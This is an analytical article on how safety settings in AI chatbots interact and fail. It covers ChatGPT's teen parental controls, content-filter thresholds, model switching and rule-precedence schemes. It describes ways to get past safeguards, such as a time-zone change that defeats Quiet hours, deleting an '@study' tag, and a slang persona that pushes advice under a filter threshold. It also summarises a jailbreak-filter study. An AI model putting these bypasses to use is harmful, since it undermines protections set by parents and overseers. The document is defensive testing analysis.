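# How safety settings in AI products interact and fail

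## Safety settings in AI products and how they interact

Safety settings are controls that limit what an AI product does. They can determine which subjects it handles with caution, which features it offers, and what hours it works. A product usually has several settings that act on the same conversations, so the effect of one can depend on how the others are set.

ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, is a good first example because the company documents its settings publicly. A parent who links an account to a teenager's account can manage eleven settings. In the list below, ChatGPT Work is the part of the product that can run code and visit websites for the user. OpenAI's help page *Managing parental controls in ChatGPT* listed these settings in late October 2026:

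| Setting | What it controls | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce sensitive content | Extra caution about sensitive or age-inappropriate material | On |
| Improve the model for everyone | Whether OpenAI may use the teen's conversations to improve its models | On |
| Reference saved memories | Whether ChatGPT draws on saved memories to personalize replies | On where available, with possible regional exceptions |
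| Health | Access to the health feature and to connected health data | On where available |
| Codex network access | Whether code run by ChatGPT Work can reach online services | On |
| Cloud browser | Whether ChatGPT Work can visit public websites with its built-in browser | On |
| Voice Mode | Spoken conversation | On |
| Image generation | Creating and editing images | On |
| Study mode | Whether new conversations start in a tutoring mode | Off |
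| Study hours | A schedule during which new conversations start in study mode | Off |
| Quiet hours | Times when the teen cannot use ChatGPT | Off |

If each setting is either on or off, every added setting doubles the number of possible combinations, so eleven settings allow 2¹¹ = 2,048. A year earlier, OpenAI's launch announcement, *Introducing parental controls* (2025), showed six toggles (sensitive content, model training, memory, voice, images and quiet hours), which allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations.

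The figure of 2,048 is only approximate. It understates the count because Quiet hours and Study hours hold schedules, so each has many more than two values. It may also overstate the number of arrangements that behave differently, since a Study hours schedule presumably changes very little if every new conversation already starts in study mode. Running a long set of prompts against every arrangement is expensive, so testers use shortcuts such as covering arrays, which are tables of test cases that include every combination of values for any two (or three, or more) settings at least once.

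The eleven settings sit on top of an age mode, a set of restrictions that a company applies to accounts registered or predicted to belong to minors. OpenAI launched its current version in August 2026 under the name ChatGPT for Teens. According to OpenAI's help page, *ChatGPT for Teens*, an eligible account enters the mode automatically when the age on the account, a verified age or an age prediction points to someone under 18, even if no parent has linked an account. Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* (2026), an outside audit of the product, describes the mode as a collection of settings, prompts, classifiers and interface features rather than a separate app or model.

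The age mode and the parent's settings overlap. A teenager cannot turn off the "Reduce sensitive content" setting while the age mode applies, though a linked parent may be able to. According to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, if the parent turns it off, the account loses that safeguard but keeps the other teen protections. In some workplaces and schools, an administrator's setting takes precedence over the personal one and may lock it. A parent who checks the switch therefore sees only some of the settings that affect the conversation.

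### Settings, configurations and interaction failures

A setting is any control that a user, parent, administrator or company can change, and a toggle is a setting with two values. A configuration is a choice of value for every setting in force. The right-hand column of the table describes one configuration, and switching Voice Mode off produces another.

An interaction failure occurs only when two or more settings have particular values together. The term comes from software testing. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, illustrates it with a few lines of code in which the faulty part runs only if a pressure reading is below 10 and a volume reading is above 300. A tester might try a pressure of 5 with a volume of 200, then a pressure of 50 with a volume of 400. Both tests would pass, even though they cover low pressure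 and high volume, because neither test combines the two.

In a hypothetical example, a parent turns on a content filter for a teenager's chatbot. The filter is a classifier that scores each prompt or reply and blocks or replaces any that score above a threshold. It should stop advice on crash dieting, but it does not recognize the term "water fast", so advice that uses the term gets through regardless of the other settings the parent or teenager has chosen. Because the failure does not depend on those settings, anyone can find it by testing the filter alone.

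Suppose the parent now has a better filter that catches the same advice in ordinary prose. The teenager selects a persona (a character, voice or tone that the model adopts), in this case a drill sergeant who speaks in clipped slang. The filter scores the reworded advice just under its threshold, so the advice reaches the screen. This failure occurs only when the filter and persona are combined. Both had passed their tests, but the filter was tested without the persona, and the persona was tested on harmless topics.

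A tester who sees nothing but the bad reply can't tell which of these happened. Sending the same prompt again with the persona off helps: if the dieting advice still comes through, the persona wasn't needed for the failure. (Models vary their replies, so one run each way is rarely enough.)

Settings can also change each other's effects when nothing has gone wrong. A teenager cannot use ChatGPT at all during Quiet hours, even if Voice Mode is on, and this override is intended. The telecommunications researcher Pamela Zave describes a similar case in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction* (1999), where two telephone features both respond to a busy line, for instance by forwarding the call or by offering voice mail. The system applies whichever has the higher priority, and the other does nothing, even though it should act according to its own description. Zave calls this interaction "entirely intentional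 and desirable". It also lets engineers add a new response to busy lines without rewriting the old ones.

Quiet hours also has a defect. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT shut down during the scheduled window and that a teenager could not get around the block from inside the app, but could by changing the device's time zone to one where the local time fell outside the window. This is an interaction failure in the strict sense, because the parent controls one setting, the child controls the other, and the block fails only when the two have particular values together.

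A parent who schedules study hours may well expect the teenager to be unable to get straight answers during homework time. In the auditors' tests, the schedule put a short "@study" tag in front of the teen's messages, and deleting the tag sent the message to ordinary ChatGPT. Common Sense Media calls this "a default, not a lock", but concedes that OpenAI's help pages accurately describe the schedule as choosing how new chats start. A parent who expects it to block straight answers has therefore misunderstood the feature.

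The sorting is open to dispute. Common Sense Media still wants OpenAI to make Study hours binding, and a parent who feels misled may not care whether the cause was a bug or the setting's name. Zave concedes that the line between good and bad interactions is often subjective, and gives an example in which the right result depends on what people want. Alice forwards her calls to Bob, and Bob forwards his to Carol. If Bob is Alice's secretary and is at Carol's phone, Alice's calls should reach him there. If Alice is only borrowing Bob's office while he is on holiday, her calls should stop at Bob's phone, because Carol is Bob's secretary and has no reason to take them. The forwarding settings are identical in both situations, and the software has no record of what the people wanted.

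### The feature interaction problem in telephony

Telephone engineers faced this problem decades before chatbots. From the 1960s, computer-controlled switches let phone companies sell optional features such as call forwarding, and different teams kept adding new ones. These features could interfere with one another, and Zave's *About Feature Interaction* dates recognition of the problem to the early 1980s. A series of workshops on it began in 1992.

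*Feature interaction* (Calder, Kolberg and colleagues, 2002), a survey of the field, opens with some small examples. In the simplest, a customer has both call waiting and forwarding when busy. If a second call arrives while the customer is talking, the network can either signal the waiting call or forward it, so only one of the two features can work.

A subtler case involves three people. A uses call screening to block outgoing calls to a list of numbers, including C's. B's phone forwards incoming calls to C when B is busy.

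1. A dials B.
2. A's screening compares the dialled number with the list. B is not on it, so the call goes ahead.
3. B's line is busy, and B's forwarding feature sends the call on to C.
4. A reaches C, a number that A's screening should have blocked.

If the network does not forward the call, A's screening works but B's forwarding fails, even though each feature works by itself. Calder and colleagues add that such cases are hard to detect because the features may act at different stages of a call and in different parts of the network.

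*Maintaining Telephone Switching Software Requirements* (Bredereke, 2002) describes parents who use call screening to restrict which numbers their children can call. A youth sets his own phone to forward calls to a blocked number, then dials his own number. Screening allows the call because his own number is permitted, and forwarding connects him to the blocked one.

Reversing the order, so that forwarding picks the final destination before screening checks it, fixes this problem but causes another, as Bredereke shows. If a customer who has blocked all outgoing long-distance calls stays with a friend in a neighbouring town and forwards incoming calls there, screening treats the forwarded calls as long-distance and blocks them all.

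Bredereke traces the problem to a concept that changed without anyone announcing it. The designers of screening assumed that the number a caller dials identifies the person the caller reaches, and forwarding made that false. He proposes redefining "the called user" once and building every service that depends on the idea on the new definition. The time-zone trick for getting around Quiet hours looks like a similar problem, since the block seems to assume that the device's clock shows the parent's local time, and another setting on the device can make that false.

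Call forwarding breaks other features in similar ways. In one of Zave's examples, Carol blocks all calls from Alice. Alice then calls Bob, whose phone forwards the call to Carol and relabels it as coming from Bob, so Carol's phone rings despite the block.

By 2002, telephone switching systems had hundreds of features, and teams usually developed and tested each one in isolation. Calder and colleagues describe a combinatorial explosion in the number of scenarios, which neither manual inspection nor simple testing could handle.

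Chatbots add a difficulty that telephone engineers mostly did not have. An engineer can write down what call screening should do and check any call against that rule. Kästner, Kang and Apel (2021), in *Feature Interactions on Steroids*, argue that components built with machine learning have no such specification, because developers use machine learning when they cannot write the rule. Their main example is a system that captions photographs with three models in a row: one detects objects, one writes several hundred candidate sentences, and one picks the best. The system's caption for a photograph of a teddy bear mentioned a computer that was not in the picture. When researchers corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse and included a person the detector had never reported. Improving one part can therefore make the whole system's output worse, and it is hard to tell which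 of the three models caused the error.

Kästner and colleagues don't think this makes the problem fundamentally new, since ordinary software also has vague or missing specifications. But ChatGPT's settings show the difference. Voice Mode is similar to a telephone feature, because a feature gate (a check in ordinary code) can make it available or unavailable, and a tester can see which. For Reduce sensitive content, OpenAI says only that ChatGPT "may respond more cautiously" to certain topics and gives no guarantee about any particular reply, so a single good or bad reply doesn't prove whether the setting works.

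### Two audits of settings in use

Much of the public evidence on how these settings work for teenagers comes from Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that reviews media and technology for families. It has published audits of two relevant products.

Common Sense Media's *Grok and @grok on X* (2026) covers Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Testing ran from November 2025 to January 22, 2026. The testers set up accounts for users aged 13 to 17, and in the app they tried both truthful and false ages. They used the iPhone app, the website grok.com and the @grok account on the social network X, and tried both the free plan and the paid SuperGrok plan. They tested text, voice, images, video and companion characters with Kids Mode, Grok's restricted setting for children, both on and off. They also tried several of the modes that change Grok's manner, including a conspiracy mode and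 a romantic one.

The Grok audit's coverage is wide for a study of its kind, which makes it the better of the two for comparing surfaces and personas. But its description of methods doesn't give the number of prompts or repeated runs, so its findings show that a failure can happen but seldom how often. Common Sense Media warns that its accounts may not have captured every harmful output. Its testers avoided sophisticated tricks that most teenagers would not know, and the group relied partly on press reports when describing sexual deepfakes.

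The ChatGPT audit is narrower and more carefully quantified. Common Sense Media ran more than 4,000 prompts in two rounds, about half before the launch of ChatGPT for Teens and half after. From July 13 to August 17, 2026, the testers used paid accounts, some registered to 13-year-olds and linked to a parent, others registered to 17-year-olds and not linked. From August 25 to September 28, they repeated the prompts and added free accounts, other ages from 13 to 17, and some accounts registered to 19-year-olds. For the mental-health part, three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of 390 different prompts warranted a crisis resource such as a hotline. Their decision served as the audit's oracle, the rule or judge that determines whether an output counts as a failure.

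The testers left every setting at its default unless they were studying a particular control. Memory, Reduce sensitive content and web search were on, and there were no custom instructions. The linked accounts therefore used just one of the 2,048 configurations for most of the testing, with Study hours and Quiet hours as the stated exceptions. This suits the audit's purpose, since many families presumably have the default settings, but it means the audit can provide little evidence about combinations. If 4,000 prompts had been spread evenly over all 2,048 configurations, each would have received about two. The testers also left out image generation, tone settings, Voice Mode and group chats.

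Common Sense Media also states other limits. The two test windows were consecutive, so a change in the underlying model between July and late September could account for a difference that looks like an effect of the teen mode. All the accounts were in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the group did not calculate how far its raters agreed. OpenAI saw a draft and Common Sense Media made some factual corrections, but OpenAI still disputes the tests of parental alerts.

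The auditor has financial and political ties to companies it rates. Common Sense Media names Anthropic, the OpenAI Foundation and Pinterest among the funders of its Youth AI Safety Institute. It acknowledges that some funders make products the institute tests, but says the institute keeps full editorial control. The Associated Press reports in *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (ABC News, 2026) that the group receives funding from OpenAI and other technology companies whose services it evaluates. On January 9, 2026, while the Grok audit was still in progress, Common Sense Media (2026) announced that it and OpenAI would jointly back a California ballot measure on children's AI safety. OpenAI competes with xAI, which is not among the industry funders the institute names.

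The ratings show no obvious favour to OpenAI, since ChatGPT for Teens was rated "unacceptable", as Grok was. Still, an overall rating depends on judgement, and a reader may reasonably discount it because of the auditor's ties. Observations such as the time-zone trick are more reliable because anyone with two linked accounts and a phone can repeat them.

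## How a setting changes what the user gets

Suppose a parent has scheduled Study hours from 4 to 6 p.m. At five o'clock a 13-year-old opens a new chat, attaches a page of Pythagorean theorem problems and asks ChatGPT to complete it. A setting can act on that request at several points:

1. Ordinary code checks whether the account may use ChatGPT now, and which features it may use. If Quiet hours were in force, the request would end here.
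2. The product adds text to what the teenager wrote. During Study hours this includes the "@study" tag.
3. A content filter may score the prompt and stop it.
4. The product picks the model that will answer, which may not be the one the user chose.
5. The model writes a reply based on all the text it has received, and a filter may score that reply too.
6. A background process may examine the conversation and, in rare cases, lead to an alert to the parent.

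The order is simplified, and not every product uses every step. It shows five ways a setting can take effect: a feature gate, added text, a content filter, a switch to another model, and a background process. Each fails differently, so a tester needs to know which one a setting uses.

### Feature gates

A feature gate uses the stored value of a setting, along with facts such as the type of account or the time of day, to determine whether a feature appears. Its code doesn't take the conversation as an input, so nothing anyone types there can change the result. For example, a teenager can't turn Voice Mode back on by arguing for it in the chat, because only the model processes those messages.

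A parent can ask ChatGPT to change some of a linked teen's controls, but nothing changes until the parent presses "Allow". The teen can ask about the same controls but can't change the ones the parent manages. Quiet hours and Study hours can't be changed in a conversation.

A gate blocks only a specific feature, though, and other settings can leave similar access open. Turning off Codex network access stops code run by ChatGPT Work from reaching online services, but it doesn't affect search, plugins, apps or the cloud browser. A parent who wants the agent offline has to find those controls separately. Turning off the Health switch removes the feature from the teen's sidebar, disconnects any health data sources and deletes the synced data, but the teen can still ask ordinary health questions, which the parent may have wanted to block too.

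A gate can also work from a wrong fact, as the time-zone trick for getting around Quiet hours shows.

### Text added to the prompt

According to OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025), study mode ran on custom system instructions, which are directions the company gives the model along with the conversation. OpenAI used them to tell the model to encourage participation, ask guiding questions and give feedback, rather than just give a solution.

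With this route, the model receives the added instructions together with the user's message, the earlier conversation, and any memories or files, and produces one reply from all of them. The instructions make some replies more likely, but no separate step checks that the reply followed them. If a student writes "I already understand this, I just need the answer to check my work", the model receives that sentence along with the instruction to ask guiding questions, and the sentence makes a direct answer more likely.

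Developers train models to give system instructions more weight than a user's messages, which makes a model more likely to follow those instructions but doesn't guarantee it. When OpenAI launched study mode, it said it had built the feature with instructions because it could revise them quickly, and that it accepted "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations" as a result. It planned to train the behaviour into its main models later. OpenAI's current help page, *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, still warns that the feature may sometimes give a direct answer.

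Other settings interfere with this route by adding more text. If memory is on, Study mode may draw on saved memories or past chats to personalize its help, and a persona adds instructions about manner that may not suit tutoring. This route also fails when the instruction isn't added, which is the main weakness of Study hours.

### Study hours and the homework tests

Common Sense Media tested Study mode with homework. In July and early August 2026, its testers gave 40 assignments to each of two accounts, one registered to a 13-year-old and one to a 17-year-old. The assignments came from an eighth-grade problem set on the Pythagorean theorem and a high-school history writing prompt. The testers attached the file and asked ChatGPT to complete it. After ChatGPT for Teens launched, they repeated the test on new accounts with the same ages.

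The new version often gave the teen a pop-up with options for how to proceed, including "Show me the answer". The pop-up appeared in 43% of responses on the 13-year-old's account, which was linked to a parent and had Study hours on. On the unlinked 17-year-old's account, where the tester used "@study", it appeared in 90%. The accounts differed in age, parental linking and how Study mode came on, so the test can't show which of these caused the gap.

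Testers could get ChatGPT to do the assignment by choosing "Show me the answer", although it occasionally still declined to give them the complete work. Otherwise, it typically walked them through the problems. The tutoring instructions therefore seem to work reasonably well for a student who leaves them in place and doesn't choose that option.

The student can also remove them by deleting the "@study" prefix, without opening a settings page or confirming the change. In the test, deleting it once was enough for a whole chat session, and ChatGPT then completed every assignment. A parent who checked the schedule afterwards would presumably have found it still on.

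The testers also ran the assignments with Study mode off. A homework reminder, which offers to switch the student to Study mode, appeared in 91% of runs. ChatGPT then completed the assignment in 80 of 80 runs. Before the launch, when it had no reminders, it completed about 80%. A change in the underlying model could explain the rise, but the reminder plainly didn't stop ChatGPT from completing the assignments.

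Like the help pages, OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) describes Study hours only as times when Study mode is "on by default". The company had made a stronger claim about the homework reminders, saying they could recognize a teen trying to shortcut an assignment and redirect them toward Study mode. A reader could easily take "redirect" to mean more than offering Study mode.

Common Sense Media wants OpenAI to remove the "Show me the answer" pop-up whenever Study mode is on. OpenAI says the pop-up gives teens agency over how they learn, and some students have good reasons to see a solution, such as checking finished work. The disagreement is partly about who should decide whether a teen can see the answer during hours a parent has set aside for study.

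OpenAI already has a stricter version for some schools. In eligible ChatGPT Edu workspaces, an administrator can require Study mode for regular conversations. ChatGPT then applies the mode automatically and hides the Study selector, so students can't use it to turn the mode off. Ordinary code guarantees that the added instructions are present in these conversations, though the model can still follow them imperfectly. The requirement doesn't cover Projects or GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT. A binding version of Study hours would presumably need similar enforcement.

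### Content filters

A content filter can check the prompt, the reply, or both. If the text passes, the user sees nothing unusual. Otherwise, the user may get an error, an empty reply, or a stock refusal.

Changing a filter setting doesn't change the model. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes filters as a barrier that prevents harmful output without directly influencing the model's behaviour. When a filter blocks a reply, the model gets no feedback. Filters therefore catch some of the replies that instructions failed to prevent, but they can't make the next reply better.

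Companies document the filters they sell to developers in more detail than those in their consumer apps. Google's *Safety settings* covers the Gemini API, which developers use to build products on Google's Gemini models. A developer can adjust filters for five categories: harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit material, dangerous content, and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past safety filters). Each filter can block content whose probability of being unsafe is high, at least medium, or at least low. All five are off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models' own safety training enough for most uses. Developers can't adjust or turn off protections against some core harms, such as content that endangers children.

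These thresholds block content based on how likely it is to be unsafe, not how severe it is. Google gives the example of "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability score, even though many people would consider the second more severe. A developer who blocks only high-probability content could therefore let the second sentence through.

The same threshold can also block different content depending on where a developer sets it. Google Cloud's filters give content both a probability score and a severity score. By default, a threshold set in code blocks content when either score reaches it, while one set in the web console uses only the probability score. Content with low probability and high severity would therefore be blocked under "block only high" in code but pass under the equivalent option in the console.

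In one of Google's code samples, whether the user sees a reply depends on both the system instruction and the filter threshold. The system instruction is "Be as mean as possible", and the prompt asks for five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. Every filter is set to its strictest threshold. In the sample output, the reply is rated medium for both probability of harassment (about 0.72) and severity, so the filter blocks it. If the developer had chosen to block only high scores, the same reply would have gone through.

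Microsoft's filters rate content by severity and, according to Microsoft, block medium- and high-severity content in both prompts and replies by default. In its Foundry platform, the labels "least restrictive" and "most restrictive" appear to be reversed. Microsoft calls the "Low" setting "least restrictive", though it describes that setting as flagging content at low severity and above, and calls "High" "most restrictive", though it flags only the most severe content. An administrator who relied on these labels would loosen the filter while trying to tighten it.

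Filters sometimes don't run. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that a request still completes if the filtering system is down or takes too long. The response includes an error message that the content wasn't filtered, but the developer's software has to check for it. To a user, an unfiltered reply looks the same as one that passed the filter.

Settings that have nothing to do with safety can weaken a filter too. Chatbots often stream a reply, showing each piece as soon as the model writes it. AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes two ways to filter streamed text in Amazon's Bedrock service:

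- In synchronous mode, the default, the service holds each piece until the scan finishes. This adds some delay.
- In asynchronous mode, the user gets each piece immediately while the scan runs in the background. Inappropriate text can reach the screen before the filter stops the rest.

Asynchronous mode also doesn't support masking sensitive information. A developer who switches to it to make a chatbot feel faster therefore loses masking without changing the masking setting. The vendor has documented this interaction failure, but a test that checked masking only in the default mode could easily miss it.

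Putting a model inside a larger system can have a similar effect. On Microsoft's support forum, a developer reported that a custom filter worked in the test panel but failed when an agent called the same model. Varshney (2025), a forum moderator, replied that the older agent workflow might not apply the filter consistently. In the current Foundry platform, a guardrail assigned to an agent fully replaces the model's guardrail, so a developer who tests only the model may learn little about the agent.

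### Switching to another model

Some settings determine which model answers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes a toggle in its chatbot, Claude, named "Switch models when a message is flagged". Classifiers check each request for a few kinds of risk, including offensive cybersecurity and some areas of biology. If they flag a request and the toggle is on (the default), Claude reruns the request on a less capable model, displays a notice and labels the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. If the toggle is off, the conversation pauses, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model.

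The toggle therefore changes only what happens after the safety check raises a flag, and the check itself stays on. Some flags aren't affected by the toggle. Opus 5 and 5.5 block attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning whatever the toggle is set to.

Flagged biology requests to Opus 5.5 go to Opus 5, and flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* lists the same two replacements for its more capable Fable 5 and 5.1 models. The replacement model's own safeguards may block the request again.

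The classifiers check everything the model reads, including memories, files, web search results and material from connected services, so a harmless question can trigger a switch because of text the user never typed. The conversation then stays on the less capable model until the user changes it back. Even after that, the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifiers again.

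The same classifiers can produce different results in different products. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes a refusal as a normal response with a code marking it as refused, and a developer has to set up any retry on another model. A flagged question might get an answer in Anthropic's app and a blank response in another company's product built on the same model.

In 2025 OpenAI announced that it would switch some sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model regardless of which model the user had selected. That October, OpenAI (2025) said that if the user had selected GPT-5 Auto or a non-reasoning model, such conversations would instead go to GPT-5 Instant, to give a helpful response more quickly. Willison (2025) quotes Nick Turley, then head of ChatGPT, saying that the switch was temporary and applied message by message. Anthropic's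 switch, by contrast, lasts until the user reverses it.

Comparisons between settings can be hard to interpret. If a tester turns memory on and the replies become more cautious, the memories may have influenced the model, or they may have triggered a classifier that brought in a different model. To tell which, the tester needs a record of which model wrote each reply. Changing models can also change the filter. Google ties its configurable filters on Google Cloud to model versions and may update them for future models, so the same threshold may block different content after an upgrade.

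### Background processes

Parental alerts may send a parent an email, text message or push notification about a conversation, but they don't change the reply the user gets. OpenAI says trained reviewers evaluate serious concerns about self-harm or disordered eating before it notifies a linked parent. The alert briefly describes the type of concern and doesn't include the conversation.

Such a process can draw on more than one message. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes work on recognizing risk that emerges gradually from cues that might seem minor on their own.

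Alerts also depend on things that don't look like alert settings. The parent's and teen's accounts must be linked, and alerts might not start for a few hours after that. They stop if either person unlinks the accounts. Alerts about disordered eating apply only to ordinary chats, so a teen who discloses it in ChatGPT Work won't trigger one.

The model and the alert system can also give the teenager conflicting impressions. In September 2026 Common Sense Media recorded ChatGPT telling a tester on a linked 16-year-old's account that it wouldn't contact parents, although notifications were on. That may be true of the model, which doesn't send the alerts, but a teenager would reasonably take it to cover the whole product.

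A tester can't check this route by reading replies. They need a linked parent account, a record of when each disclosure happened, and enough waiting time to tell a late alert from a missing one.

### Do stacked filters add up?

Developers often compensate for one filter's weaknesses by adding another. Suppose two filters each miss 10% of harmful prompts, and a prompt gets through only if both miss it. If the misses are independent, the combined miss rate is 0.10 × 0.10 = 1%.

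Independence is a strong assumption. If each filter misses a share *p* of harmful prompts and their misses have correlation *ρ*, the share that both miss is

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.10 and *ρ* = 0.5, the probability that both filters miss a prompt is 0.01 + 0.045 = 0.055, or 5.5%. If the first filter misses a prompt, the second misses it 55% of the time rather than 10%. At a correlation of 1, the filters miss the same prompts, so the second adds no protection.

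False alarms accumulate across filters. If each of two filters wrongly blocks 2% of harmless prompts and their errors are independent, together they block 1 − 0.98² = 3.96%. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the filters block more of the same harmless prompts, and the combined rate falls to 2.98%.

The table applies these rates to 10,000 hypothetical prompts, of which 100 are harmful:

| Arrangement | Harmful prompts missed | Harmless prompts blocked |
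|---|---|---|
| One filter | 10 | 198 |
| Two filters, independent errors | 1 | 392 |
| Two filters, errors correlated at 0.5 | 5.5 | 295 |
| Two identical filters | 10 | 198 |

If the filters' errors are independent, the second filter stops nine more harmful prompts and blocks 194 more harmless ones. If the errors are correlated, it stops 4.5 more harmful prompts and blocks 97 more harmless ones. Whether either trade is worthwhile depends on the harm the prompts could cause.

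Even filters from different companies can make correlated errors, because some prompts are hard for all of them. Suppose 90% of harmful prompts use ordinary language, and each filter misses 5% of them. The other 10% use slang, and each filter misses 55% of those. Each filter's overall miss rate is still 10%. If the filters' errors are independent within each group, 0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55² = 3.25% of harmful prompts get past both filters, more than three times the 1% found by multiplying the overall miss rates. A persona that made the model reply in slang would move more text into the difficult group and weaken both filters.

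For this reason, two vendors' separate accuracy figures can't show how well their filters work together. A tester has to run both filters on the same prompts and count how many both miss.

Abdulkadir (2025), in *Auto-Tuning Safety Guardrails for Black-Box Large Language Models*, tested a different kind of stack, which combined safety instructions with a filter, on Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model that was already old by then. Four instructions could each be on or off, two for resisting jailbreaks and two for refusing malware requests. The filter could be off, "mild" or "strict". Abdulkadir tested all 48 configurations (2⁴ × 3), each on 50 malware prompts, 50 jailbreak prompts and 50 harmless ones.

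Averaging the published results over the different combinations of safety text gives these shares of exchanges that the study's classifier judged harmful:

| Filter mode | Malware prompts | Jailbreak prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 98% | 39% |
| "Mild" | 44% | 90% | 23% |
| "Strict" | 47% | 92% | 28% |

The names of the modes are misleading. The mild filter replaces a reply when the estimated probability of harm is at least 0.5, and the strict filter does so only when it is at least 0.8. The strict filter should therefore block less, and on average it does. Abdulkadir highlights a comparison with the opposite result. Without any safety text, the strict filter cut the malware rate from 48% to 38%, while the mild filter cut it only to 44%. But the difference between the filters is only three of 50 prompts, and the model generated new replies for each configuration,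 so chance could easily account for it.

The safety text did little against attacks. With no filter, adding all four pieces moved the malware rate from 48% to 50% and the jailbreak rate from 98% to 96%. One configuration with three pieces and no filter reached 60% on malware, but again the sample is too small to attribute the increase to the text. Abdulkadir reports that adding safety text to a filter gives better results on harmless prompts than the filter alone. But with the mild filter, the rate on those prompts was 22% both with no safety text and with all four pieces. The best combination reached 16%, a difference of three prompts.

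Abdulkadir also tried an automated search, which tested 24 configurations on ten prompts from each set and then retested the best five in full. It found configurations about as good as the full grid's best in roughly an eighth of the time. The faster search is useful only if the scores are sound.

There is good reason to doubt these scores, because the same classifier served as both the filter and the oracle, and Abdulkadir acknowledges that the two would share any blind spot. The study may also have counted blocked attacks as successful ones, in which case its jailbreak figures greatly understate how much the filter helped. The mild filter replaces every reply that scores 0.5 or more with a stock refusal. If the oracle uses the same cut-off, then in every exchange it still counts as harmful, the user must have seen that refusal, and the classifier must have flagged the exchange because of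 the hostile prompt. This would explain why 14 of the 16 configurations with the mild filter have a jailbreak rate of exactly 90%, almost regardless of their safety text.

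## Which setting wins when two conflict

Either of two stacked filters can block a reply, so they don't conflict, but other settings can. Suppose a 15-year-old's account is in an age mode that bars romantic roleplay, but the teenager selects a flirtatious persona that allows it, and a parent has changed a setting to allow it too. The product's precedence rule then determines whether the teenager's next request for romantic roleplay is allowed.

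Security engineers have standard precedence rules for a similar problem, deciding who may open a file or use a system. *eXtensible Access Control Markup Language (XACML) Version 3.0 Plus Errata 01* (2017), from the industry standards body OASIS, contains a well-defined set. It describes large organizations in which the IT, personnel, legal and finance departments may each manage part of the security policy. Many separate systems enforce that policy, so getting a single view of the safeguards in force is almost impossible. A teenager's chatbot account has the same problem on a smaller scale, since the company, a parent, a school and the teenager may all choose settings.

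### Deny-overrides, permit-overrides and first-applicable

XACML treats each rule as a small function. It takes a request and returns "permit", "deny", or "not applicable" if the rule doesn't cover that request. (A fourth value, "indeterminate", marks an error.) A combining algorithm then turns the separate results into one decision. Three of the algorithms that OASIS defines are easy to apply to AI settings:

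- Under deny-overrides, a single "deny" settles the matter, whatever the other rules return.
- Under permit-overrides, a single "permit" settles it.
- Under first-applicable, the software goes through the rules in a fixed order and uses the first result that is "permit" or "deny".

In the roleplay example, the age mode returns "deny", while the persona and the parent's setting both return "permit":

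| Combining algorithm | What decides | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides | The age mode's "deny" | Refused |
| Permit-overrides | Either of the two "permit" results | Allowed |
| First-applicable, age mode first | The age mode | Refused |
| First-applicable, persona or parent's setting first | Whichever comes first | Allowed |

Three settings can be ordered in six ways. The age mode comes first in two of them, so first-applicable blocks the roleplay in those two and allows it in the other four, even though the settings themselves don't change.

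The algorithms also differ in what happens when a company adds a setting. Under deny-overrides, a new setting can never turn a refusal into permission, so a team that adds a persona can't accidentally allow something the age mode forbids. Under permit-overrides, one permissive setting cancels every restriction on the requests it covers. Under first-applicable, the effect depends on where the team places the new setting in the order.

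This makes deny-overrides the natural choice for child safety, but one mistaken "deny" blocks a harmless reply no matter how many other rules permit it, so false alarms accumulate in stacked filters. Deny-overrides also protects a user only if each rule still returns the right result. When the drill-sergeant persona's slang pushed dieting advice below the filter's threshold, the filter returned no "deny", so nothing overrode the persona.

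A product can use different algorithms to combine settings at different levels, as XACML allows. It could combine the persona and the parent's setting with permit-overrides, then combine the result with the age mode using deny-overrides. The first step would allow the roleplay, but the second would refuse it. How one pair of settings interacts is therefore a poor guide to how other pairs do.

Two more algorithms cover what happens when no rule gives a clear answer. Deny-unless-permit refuses any request that no rule permits, and permit-unless-deny allows any request that no rule denies. Under permit-unless-deny, a rule that crashes therefore has the same effect as one that permits the request. Similarly, when Microsoft's content filtering system is down, the request still completes.

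OASIS also defines a rule called only-one-applicable, which returns "indeterminate" if more than one policy covers a request. In the roleplay example, all three settings apply, so the result would be an error. The rule would work poorly in a live chatbot, but a company could use it before launch to find requests that more than one setting covers.

### What "off" means

The example assumes that the parent's setting returns "permit". But a parent who turns off a restriction may only have withdrawn a "deny", in which case the setting returns "not applicable".

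Whether a setting returns "not applicable" or "permit" can change the outcome. If the parent's setting returns "not applicable" and the persona still returns "permit", first-applicable blocks the roleplay in three of the six orders instead of two. If the persona also returns "not applicable", because it only changes the chatbot's manner, the age mode's "deny" is the only result left, so all three algorithms block the roleplay.

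ChatGPT's parental controls include switches of both kinds. OpenAI explains that turning most of them off hides or blocks a feature, while turning them on makes it available with other protections still in place. Some of the controls work differently:

| Setting | Effect when on | Effect when off |
|---|---|---|
| Voice Mode | Permits the feature, subject to other protections | Denies the feature |
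| Quiet hours | Denies all use at the scheduled times | Not applicable |
| Reduce sensitive content | Adds caution on certain subjects | Not applicable |
| Study mode | Starts eligible new conversations in study mode | Not applicable; the teen can still use study mode |

A parent who turns every setting off, hoping for the strictest configuration, would remove some of the restrictions. Doing so disables Voice Mode, but it also turns off "Reduce sensitive content", which may let the teenager see more sensitive content.

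### Settings that can never take effect

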